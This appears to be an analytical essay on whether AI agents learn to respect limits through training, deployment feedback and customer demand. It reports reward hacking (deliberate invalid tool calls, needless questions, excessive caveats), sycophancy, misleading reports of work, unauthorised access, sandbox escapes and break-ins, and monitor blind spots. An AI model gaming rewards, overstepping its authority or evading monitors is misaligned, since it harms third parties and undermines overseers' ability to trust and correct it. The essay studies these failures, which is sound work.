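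Agents' success rates in OpenAI's research data vary widely, but the differences don't neatly separate execution from judgment. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though code is normally one of the easier things to check automatically. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents in the same report still struggled with research judgment and with planning experiments, and work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. So a task with a clear test isn't always easy for agents, though Epoch AI has found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply.

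The argument is much weaker for judgment about limits. Reading a colleague's mailbox doesn't ruin a task, so $p$ doesn't include it, and it doesn't hurt the agent's chance of success more on a longer task. Overstepping can even help the agent more on long tasks. Suppose each decision has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task, and a forbidden shortcut lets the agent skip half of the decisions. The shortcut raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on a task of 20 decisions, and from 37% to 61% on a task of 200. If a judge catches 60% of oversteps and wrongly flags 10% of innocent runs, the penalty needed to give the permitted path a higher expected reward rises from about 9% of the reward for completion to about 48%.

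Overstepping does hurt an agent's performance when it damages things that the agent needs later. An agent that deletes a file on the first day of a task and needs it on the third will fail, and training on long tasks should teach it to be careful with such files. That training won't teach it to be careful with things that matter only to other people. In one of the lapses that OpenAI's monitor missed, for example, the model tried without a good reason to get into computing resources that belonged to other employees. It failed to get in, but the attempt didn't hurt its performance on its task.

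Longer tasks make shortcuts more attractive, but developers can counter this by penalizing oversteps in the score. The penalty has more effect on longer runs, which offer more chances to detect an overstep. Even a weak detector becomes significant over many decisions. If an agent oversteps at 0.5% of its decisions, and a detector catches one overstep in ten and fails the run each time, the agent loses about 1% of its successes on a run of 20 decisions and about 10% on a run of 200.

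The same training can improve one kind of judgment without improving the other, as it can with memory for instructions. On a long task, an agent that forgets what it's supposed to build will fail, so rewarding completion trains it to remember the goal. An agent that forgets it was supposed to keep the results private can still succeed, so it learns to remember that instruction only if the developer scores whether it kept them private.

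## What models can learn from real use

In the lab, developers can score an agent only on the limits they thought to write down. Customers often react when an agent does something they didn't want, even if they never wrote down a rule against it. By 2026, at least one company was training on these reactions, known as deployment feedback, within hours.

A model normally learns nothing lasting while it works for a customer, because its weights stay fixed. For it to learn from that work, the developer has to record what happened, turn the record into a reward, a worked example or a test, and train a new version. The new version can learn only what the reward, example or test captures.

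### How a reaction reaches the model

A rating is the easiest reaction to collect. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use these as one of several scores in RL. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists other scores, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and explains that the scores' relative weights shape the model's behavior. A thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, so the developer learns that something went wrong but not what.

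Users reveal more when they change an agent's work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such changes at the Chinese company Tencent to train a model that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats the text now there as the right answer. Another language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and the code model learns to produce the programmer's final version directly. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the model kept improving with more data.

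The method assumes that users will fix whatever is wrong because they are responsible for the outcome. That is reasonable for code that the programmer has to run. But the final text records only the result, not how the agent got there. If an agent searches a manager's mailbox to improve an email and the user sends the draft unchanged, the method would store the draft as a perfect answer.

Interruptions and complaints bear more directly on judgment about limits. A user who stops an agent, refuses it permission, or writes "I didn't ask for that" is objecting to a particular action. It is hard to make that one action count in training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes a reward for the whole run. To solve this, Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, sees how the hint changes the model's next step, and trains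 the model to take that step without the hint. Cursor has used this method to correct tool errors, coding style and communication. A complaint about an overstep could supply such a hint.

Developers can also use interruptions to improve external safeguards without changing the model. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the run continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which improves the product but doesn't teach the model anything about permission.

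Incidents are the slowest source of lessons, because someone has to investigate a bad run and rebuild the situation as a test before the developer can use it to guide training or decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes investigations of such incidents in the documentation that the company thinks developers should have before continuing any frontier RL run.

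### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its programming agent on customers' work as they do it. Software in the customer's editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

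Cursor works this quickly so that the model it is training is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Feedback on an older version is harder to learn from, and it makes the developer more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a great many interactions.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or say how long an edit had to remain to count. The first two figures are modest evidence of better judgment, since users usually want the edits they keep, although some edits remain because nobody read them.

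Composer also learned to game the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, Composer started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward function favored asking no matter how often the agent did it, and the agent made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

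The break-even rule for admitting ignorance also covers questions, once asking has a cost $k$. If a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one costs $c$, and the user would keep the edit with probability $p$, editing pays better than asking when

$$p>\frac{c-k}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$, raising the penalty $k$ for asking a question from 0 to 0.4 means the agent should ask only when its chance of success is below 30%, instead of 50%. The developer can therefore make the agent ask more or less often by changing $k$. But the agent still decides based on whether the user will keep the edit, not whether she authorised it, so it has no reason to ask about an unauthorised edit that nine users in ten would keep.

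*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes something similar in Anthropic's RL, where a model got a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview to remove this and another unwanted habit. Asking questions and admitting doubt are both signs of good judgment, but in both companies' training the model learned to produce these signs because they were rewarded.

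Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and their complaints reveal the exploit. This is true of exploits that bother users, but Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and a company that wasn't tracking that rate might have found them much later.

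### Situations that nobody thought to test

The best argument that real use will narrow the gap is that it includes situations developers would not have invented. Jackson and colleagues point out that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. What a model is permitted to do depends mostly on the person. Customers can object to anything a model does, whereas both authorization benchmarks counted only the kinds of overstep their designers had listed.

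OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test unreleased models on real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the last response, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automatic graders then look for misbehaviour. In the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI analysed, the only new kind of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series was "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this as a search. OpenAI says the method would have revealed the habit before release. Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than standard benchmarks are. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the benchmarks.

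Forecasts based on real conversations can still be inaccurate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, reports that the method underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behave. This problem is worse for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in a run. In later experiments on agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, and a classifier could barely distinguish the results from real runs.

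OpenAI makes a stronger claim about tests built from incidents. After it paused its long-running model, whose persistence had led it past several restrictions, it wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which here means limited use by its own staff. As evidence, it says it had seen no serious attempt to get around safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, and that the replay of earlier misbehaviour went much better.

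Neither the replay nor the weeks without a serious case shows that the training worked. OpenAI ran the replay with its new monitor switched on to find out what the monitor would catch, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself had become more careful. OpenAI adds that a model won't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The weeks without a serious case followed several changes, including better training, the monitor and more control for users. OpenAI doesn't report how many tests it wrote or how the model scored on them before and after. A comparison with a model that had the monitor but not the extra training would have done much to show whether the training helped.

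Outsiders may soon be able to check whether OpenAI's models behave as intended, which is known as alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the research organisation Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

A September 2026 Anthropic report describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations and left internet access on by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic recreated the situation as a test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

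This is better evidence of improvement than OpenAI's, because Anthropic gave the same test to different models. It's still hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The incidents also came from evaluations, not from customers, so they show what a developer can learn from investigating a failure rather than from ordinary feedback.

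Anthropic also looked for causes in its training and found that adding exercises in good behaviour to RL reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, on a test it had kept out of training. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that rewarded cheating. That model tried to break out of simulated test environments and attack other systems, which the company's released models didn't do to the same degree. An incident can therefore be useful for more than the one test it produces, if it leads the developer to a faulty reward that affects behaviour elsewhere. Faulty rewards are common, since Anthropic flagged over 10% of its practice environments when it reviewed them in the spring.

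### Oversteps that users don't notice

Users can penalise only what they notice. Suppose that an overstep no one notices earns an agent 0.05 more than the permitted path, perhaps because the email is slightly better, and that an overstep the user notices costs it 1. If users notice a share $d$ of oversteps, the average reward for overstepping is

$$0.05\,(1-d)-d$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is below $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%. Training then makes the overstep more common, even though users dislike it every time they see it. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the threshold to about 1%, at the risk of making the agent timid.

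Customers are likely to miss more than the automatic judges in laboratory training do, because a judge can read every tool call, while a customer who asked for an email will probably read only the email.

Users also notice some kinds of overstep much more often than others. If they notice half of all wrongly deleted files, each wrong deletion gets an average reward of $-0.475$, and the agent will quickly learn to stop. If they notice only 1% of the times it reads private records, each read gets an average of about $+0.04$, so the agent would learn to do it more.

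The share of oversteps that users notice can also fall while the agent's behaviour stays the same. When users notice 10% of oversteps, each earns an average reward of $-0.055$, so training discourages them. If users come to trust the agent and notice only 3%, the average becomes about $+0.02$. People tend to check a machine less as it gets better, so an agent's improving execution could lead training to encourage its remaining oversteps.

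### When users like the wrong answer

Users sometimes reward bad behaviour even when they can see it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it far too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

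The GPT‑4o update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

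OpenAI also relied on user reactions when it decided to release the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted positively. The evidence that the update was safe was therefore the same general kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

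Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user comparisons look good. It began adding tests for flattery and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to comment. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and much more to long-term satisfaction. By 2026 it was replaying real conversations with unreleased models and counting 20 kinds of misbehaviour, a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

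The model learned to flatter people from real use, and two days of full release exposed the fault, which OpenAI's tests had missed. The flattery was unusually easy to see because it appeared in answers that people could read and share. An agent trained on approval could learn less visible forms of the same habit, such as carrying out a weak plan without raising concerns or reporting an uncertain result as a success. Customers would like that until the plan failed, and by then their approval would already have gone into training.

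A model may be out of date by the time users form a considered opinion of its work. If Cursor waited 30 days to find out whether customers regretted an edit, and released a new version every five hours, the feedback would concern a model 144 versions old. Cursor shortened its cycle to avoid such stale data. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will be judging a finished result. Judging finished results would help with mistakes that show up when the work is done, but not with ones that take a month to appear.

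### How many runs a rare harm takes to find

Small risks add up over many runs just as they do over many decisions, so a long clean record is evidence that a harm is rare. To be 95% confident that its rate is below $p$ per run, a developer needs enough clean runs $n$ to bring $(1-p)^n$ down to 5%, which takes

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs with no failures found. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the failures that occur, it takes about 3 million. An agent that customers run a million times a month produces 300,000 runs in nine days, so popular products can collect enough data if someone examines every run and the model stays the same.

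Frequent retraining makes the second condition difficult to meet. At a million runs a month, each version in a five-hour cycle would complete about 6,900 runs, and even if all of them were clean, that would rule out only harm rates above roughly 1 in 2,300. Earlier versions provide some evidence about the current one, but how much depends on what the last few updates changed. The small number of runs per version also limits training, since about 93% of updates would include no example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs. A $1 million accident at that rate costs as much on average as a $50 mistake in every fifth run, but over 100,000 runs the developer would have about 20,000 examples of the mistake and one of the accident.

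OpenAI's replays have similar limits. The company says it can't expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that a million-run sample would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including one. The company's several weeks without a serious incident are also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs they included. If staff completed 1,000 long sessions in that time, the clean record would rule out only incident rates above about 3 in 1,000.

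Tests built from real incidents avoid some of the difficulty of studying rare harms, because a harm is often rare only because the situation that triggers it is rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs in total. But when it recreated the circumstances of the worst one, the model did something severely harmful most of the time. A developer can measure an 80% rate with 20 runs, and a rate that high gives RL plenty of failures to train on.

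Somebody has to discover the incident first. Anthropic's earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. That break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in its own logs in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### Which errors real use can correct

Training on real use should work best for errors that are frequent and that users quickly notice and regret. Examples include rewriting code the user wanted left alone, asking questions already answered in the request, and continuing to work after the job is finished. Many failures of judgment about the work are like this because they waste the user's time or force her to redo something, so Cursor's small gains are to be expected. Choosing what to work on is the exception. The user normally picks the goal, and if it was a poor one she may not find out for months, so her reaction to the agent's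 work is weak evidence of whether the goal was good.

User feedback can't be relied on to correct errors that are rare, hidden or harmful to someone other than the user. When an agent reads a colleague's mailbox to write an email, the user, not the colleague, rates the email, and she may be better off because of the search. Dong and colleagues assume that the user will put things right, but here she sees nothing wrong. The same problem affects a large part of judgment about limits, including the most common overstep in the drift benchmark, reading data that the task didn't need.

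Developers can find some hidden errors by running an automatic reviewer over real runs. If the reviewer caught even 10% of unnecessary reads, the reward in the earlier example would discourage them. The reviewer needs a record of what each customer allowed, and the developer needs permission to review the runs. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed, and left out business accounts and Codex traffic, where an agent is most likely to handle other people's records. Reviewers can also be wrong in the cases that matter most. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it relied on the model's written statement that everything was simulated.

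Developers still depend on external safeguards against harms too rare for models to learn from. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolation, blocking and monitoring alongside alignment. The company's approach during research is to keep its models contained.

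## Whether customers' demand for reliability will force judgment training

Customers should also be reluctant to buy an agent that deletes the wrong files. The argument that their demand for reliability will close the gap between judgment and execution depends on four premises. Overstepping must cost buyers money. Buyers must notice it and trace it to the model. Better judgment must be cheaper for them than permissions, checking and other external safeguards. Developers must respond by training judgment rather than spending the effort on something else.

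These premises mostly hold for judgment about the work, because buyers can see the time and money an agent wastes by following a bad plan. They are much less likely to hold for judgment about limits.

### What an overstep costs the buyer

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to programming tools. A language model found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts about how an agent had handled a task, excluding complaints that the agent wasn't capable of the task. In 7.5% of them the agent had taken on work outside the task, in 4.2% it had done something consequential without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it should have gone ahead.

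Going outside the task made up 7.5% of complaints, not 7.5% of runs. People post about what surprises or annoys them, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a check. Still, the shares give some idea of what users complain to each other about. Agents that kept running without getting anywhere accounted for 15.4% of the complaints, ignored instructions for 13.0%, and false reports of finished work for 10.3%. Some of the ignored instructions were probably limits on what the agent could do, but a developer who fixed the biggest problems in these posts first would start with judgment about the work.

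Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. One user discarded all of an agent's work and redid the fix by hand after finding changes outside the scope of a programming task. This clearly took extra time, but the user rated the overstep only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again, so the agent's developer probably didn't lose a customer.

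People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less severe, and were more willing to keep delegating, than people who had only imagined it. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, where people give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they have experienced. Another explanation is that the study recruited heavy users of agents, so it missed people who had given up on agents after a bad experience. Most participants were individual users, many of them engineers and researchers, and a firm's purchasing department might react differently.

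Serious oversteps by AI agents could reduce sales. The 17 people who rated agents bypassing security controls put the severity of this failure at about 4.2 out of 5 on average, and it discouraged them from delegating in the future more than most other failures did. Five of the 17 said they had experienced it.

### Whether the buyer notices, and whom she blames

The users in the study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, average severity and average ease of noticing had a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing security controls and acting without asking were both among the failures rated severe and hard to notice. Although many raters had never experienced the failure they were rating, and some may have considered it serious because it was hidden, buyers still don't expect to notice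 the oversteps that worry them most.

Only 1 of 14 people surveyed said an agent had ever exposed their information to someone who shouldn't have it. This may rarely happen, or people may rarely find out, and the survey results don't show which.

A buyer who notices an overstep also has to decide what caused it. It could be the model, the scaffolding, the permissions her company set, or the wording of her request. When Mittal and colleagues asked what people would change in the longer term, the most common answer, at 36%, was the instructions they gave the agent. For failures involving the agent's authority, people often proposed changing its permissions. Both responses are sensible, but the customer keeps using the same model, and the developer may never hear that anything went wrong.

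A firm would need to know which model is better before switching, and it can hardly find that out on its own. Suppose one model oversteps in 10% of runs and another in 15%. By the usual statistical standard, a buyer would have to review about 685 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per review, this would take about 228 hours, and the developers might well have replaced both models by then.

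Complaints about more visible failures seem to be falling. The share of complaints about agents that ignored instructions or departed from an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months of posts. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, and that users then gave them larger tasks, which led to more complaints about wasted time and money. This is consistent with customers pushing developers to fix the failures they can see. But these figures are shares of all complaints, so a rise in one kind lowers the share of the others even if agents haven't improved.

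### Restricting the agent or paying for judgment

Suppose that a company runs an agent 1,000 times a month on work worth $20 a run. The agent oversteps in 10% of runs, and each overstep costs the company an average of $30, mostly in staff time to put things right. The company has several options:

- It can accept the losses.
- It can have someone check every run for three minutes, at $60 an hour, which catches 70% of oversteps before they cost anything.
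- It can pay an administrator $500 a month to restrict the agent's permissions. This prevents 90% of oversteps but also blocks 4% of useful runs.
- It can pay extra for a model with better judgment that oversteps 80% less often.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the options compete.

| Choice | Cost of the choice, per run | Remaining losses, per run | Total, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
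| Accept the losses | $0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Check every run | $3.00 | $0.90 | $3.90 |
| Restrict permissions | $1.30 | $0.30 | $1.60 |
| Better model | extra price | $0.60 | $0.60 + extra price |
| Better model and restricted permissions | $1.30 + extra price | $0.06 | $1.36 + extra price |

If the company couldn't restrict the agent's permissions, it would pay up to $2.40 more per run for the better model. Because it can, it would pay at most $1.00 more, and only if it then lifted the restrictions. If it kept them, as a cautious company might, the better model would be worth only 24 cents more per run. So the company restricts the agent unless the better model costs little extra. With the restrictions, the product oversteps in 1% of runs instead of 10%, but the model hasn't changed, so the rate will return to 10% if the company later gives it wider access.

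More generally, the company prefers better judgment to permissions when the extra price $x$ satisfies

$$x<a+bV-(g-h)\,rL$$

where $a$ is the administrator's cost per run, $b$ is the share of useful runs that permissions block, $V$ is the value of a run, $g$ and $h$ are the shares of oversteps that permissions and better judgment prevent, $r$ is the overstep rate, and $L$ is the average loss.

Restrictions are expensive when work is open-ended. If they blocked 15% of useful runs, they would cost $3.80 per run in total, and the company would do better to accept the losses or pay up to $2.40 for judgment. Restrictions are also expensive for small customers, because at 100 runs a month the administrator costs $5 a run. Demand for judgment should therefore come mostly from small customers and those with varied work. A vendor can reduce small customers' demand by writing one set of sensible default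 permissions for everybody.

The company's demand for reliability also depends on how much of its losses it notices. If it notices only a quarter, it thinks oversteps cost 75 cents a run, so restricting permissions no longer looks worthwhile and the better model looks worth at most 60 cents.

Even a small extra charge per run could pay for a lot of training. A developer whose customers run its agent 100 million times a month would earn $24 million a month from an extra 24 cents a run, and it has to train the model only once. But customers would pay extra only if they could tell that the new model has better judgment.

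Permissions also work badly against some oversteps because they control which tools an agent can use, not what it uses them for. An agent that writes follow-up emails needs access to a mailbox, and a rule that lets it read the thread it is answering usually lets it read the others too, unless someone writes a much narrower rule. If permissions prevented only 40% of oversteps, restricting the agent would cost $3.10 per run, slightly more than accepting the losses, and the company would again pay up to $2.40 for better judgment. So demand for judgment should be strongest for oversteps like unnecessary reading, which are also among the hardest for a buyer to notice.

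Restrictions also hide the problem from the developer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when safeguards block an action, the company learns less about how the model would behave without them. A product with good permissions therefore gives the developer fewer examples to train on, even if many customers use it.

### When users write the rules themselves

Prevention rates as low as 40% do occur, at least when ordinary people set the permissions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and the last wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each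 of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. Yan's counts imply that they blocked about 40% of the seven actions. The people who approved every action individually blocked 20 percentage points more than the rule writers, and the automatic reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than them, but the margins of error allow differences as small as 8 and 3 points. The rules cut the average number of permission prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

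Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already working. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the request. Participants approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It's debatable whether an action the user approved is still an overstep. Yan counts it as one because it fell outside the assigned task, but some participants may have considered the action and been happy with it, while others probably approved it without much thought. The study can't show how many did each, and no participant risked losing real money or files. The three groups' systems also differed in several ways, so Yan compares them only as whole designs.

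Companies can do better than this by having a specialist write the rules and making more of them "never", but enforcing such rules still requires knowing what each tool does. Yan built software that classifies tools from their descriptions and tested it on 100 new tools, many of them deliberately difficult. It agreed with human labels on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, but on how sensitive the data was for only about 78%. A rule against reading private information would therefore miss some tools that read it and block others that don't.

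Better judgment is more valuable when permission controls fail to stop an AI from taking extra actions. But most participants who approved the extra actions didn't see a problem with them, and customers won't pay to fix a problem they don't see.

### OpenAI holds back a model

Developers' response to these pressures is easier to observe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model had poor judgment about limits and did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It sometimes told users something inaccurate about what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

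But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. She described a trade-off between persistence and respecting limits, much like the one OpenAI had seen in its persistent long-running model. So the gap between execution and judgment about limits had widened in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI decided that the model wasn't fit to sell.

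The reason for pulling Astra 6.1 is harder to establish. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he's right, the decision is what the argument from customer demand predicts.

OpenAI also had regulatory and reputational reasons to cancel the release. Days earlier, it had disclosed that another of its models had slipped past its internet restrictions, and Florida's attorney general was attacking the company. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that people want to know that companies develop AI safely. The spokesperson also promised to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide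 rules. A company under investigation for agents that got around their restrictions has good reason not to release another one, whatever its customers think.

The decision also set OpenAI back fairly little. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further RL, so it lost one release and kept most of the work. However, thezvi judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear lead at the time, so OpenAI was giving up a chance to catch up. All three motives favored the decision that week, so it is impossible to tell from this decision alone whether customers' demand for reliability would have been enough.

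OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, is more informative. According to the company's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, particularly on agent tasks. But they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. Problems with honest reporting were one of the two reasons GPT-6.1 failed, and OpenAI released the new models with a known weakness in the same area.

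The standard for judgment seems to have been roughly "no worse than the last model, on most tests", while execution kept improving. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" in capability for improving AI itself. Thezvi thinks that matching the old scores means judgment is getting worse, because newer models are better at recognising tests and so can pass them more easily without good judgment. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of knowing when it was being tested. But one OpenAI study provides some evidence against this worry. Models that scored better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use, and models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

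Customers can easily tell when an agent gives up, but they would struggle to notice when its report leaves out an obstacle. Customer demand would therefore explain why laziness improved and reporting didn't, but one release is too little evidence to be confident.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also uses its own agents, so after the July breach of Hugging Face it faced the same choice as the company in the buyer's calculation. It could restrict its models, train them to respect limits, or do both.

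OpenAI used both restrictions and judgment training, but the restrictions came faster and it relied on them more. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened its security, set teams of agents to try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates the whole cluster of computers. It says this is because it can't yet fully rely on a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm.

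This was reasonable, since a company can cut a cable in an afternoon, while training better judgment takes longer and might not work. The imaginary company restricts its agent for the same reason. But containment was still incomplete. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

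OpenAI also changed its approach to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines published in late September, in which the company advises developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, adjust their graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and review training data by hand as well as with agents. Anthropic's experiment with rewarded cheating suggests that following this advice would probably improve judgment about limits. But these are guidelines, and they cover only RL training. OpenAI also says that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

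Customer demand explains little of this. Hugging Face hadn't bought the run that broke into its systems, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pressure came from victims, journalists and governments, and from OpenAI's own interest in protecting its research infrastructure from its models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for government measures that change developers' incentives, which it would have less reason to do if it thought the market already provided the right incentives.

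### A product whose customers need it to stay in scope

Security testing is the strongest case for the argument that customer demand will force judgment training. A firm that hires a tester lists the systems the tester may attack, and a tester who strays onto someone else's systems may be committing a crime. Buyers therefore care a great deal about scope, and security teams are unusually likely to notice an overstep because they keep detailed logs.

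In November 2026 OpenAI released a model for these buyers, which it advertises in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports a test in which the model could attack a service outside its target. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, about an eightieth of the 5.51% rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its execution also improved, as its score on a related test of how often a model can exploit a known weakness rose by about half, from 32.1% to 48.5%.

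If those figures hold up outside OpenAI's tests, they show that a developer can improve both abilities in the same model when its customers need both. But the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and cover one kind of overstep that it knew to look for. GPT-6 Astra, on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, also did well on OpenAI's scope test and still overstepped in AISI's simulations. Governments also worry about hacking by AI, so customers weren't alone in wanting this result.

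According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI still recommended that buyers use external safeguards: isolation, review of the model's actions and human oversight of high-risk work. These buyers pay for judgment and restrictions together because a single overstep can be expensive enough to justify both.

### Pressures in the other direction

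Buyers also dislike needless questions, but perhaps less than developers fear. People in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated their severity at about 1.9 out of 5 on average, among the lowest of any failure. Reddit also has few complaints about them, but this is weaker evidence because today's agents may seldom ask.

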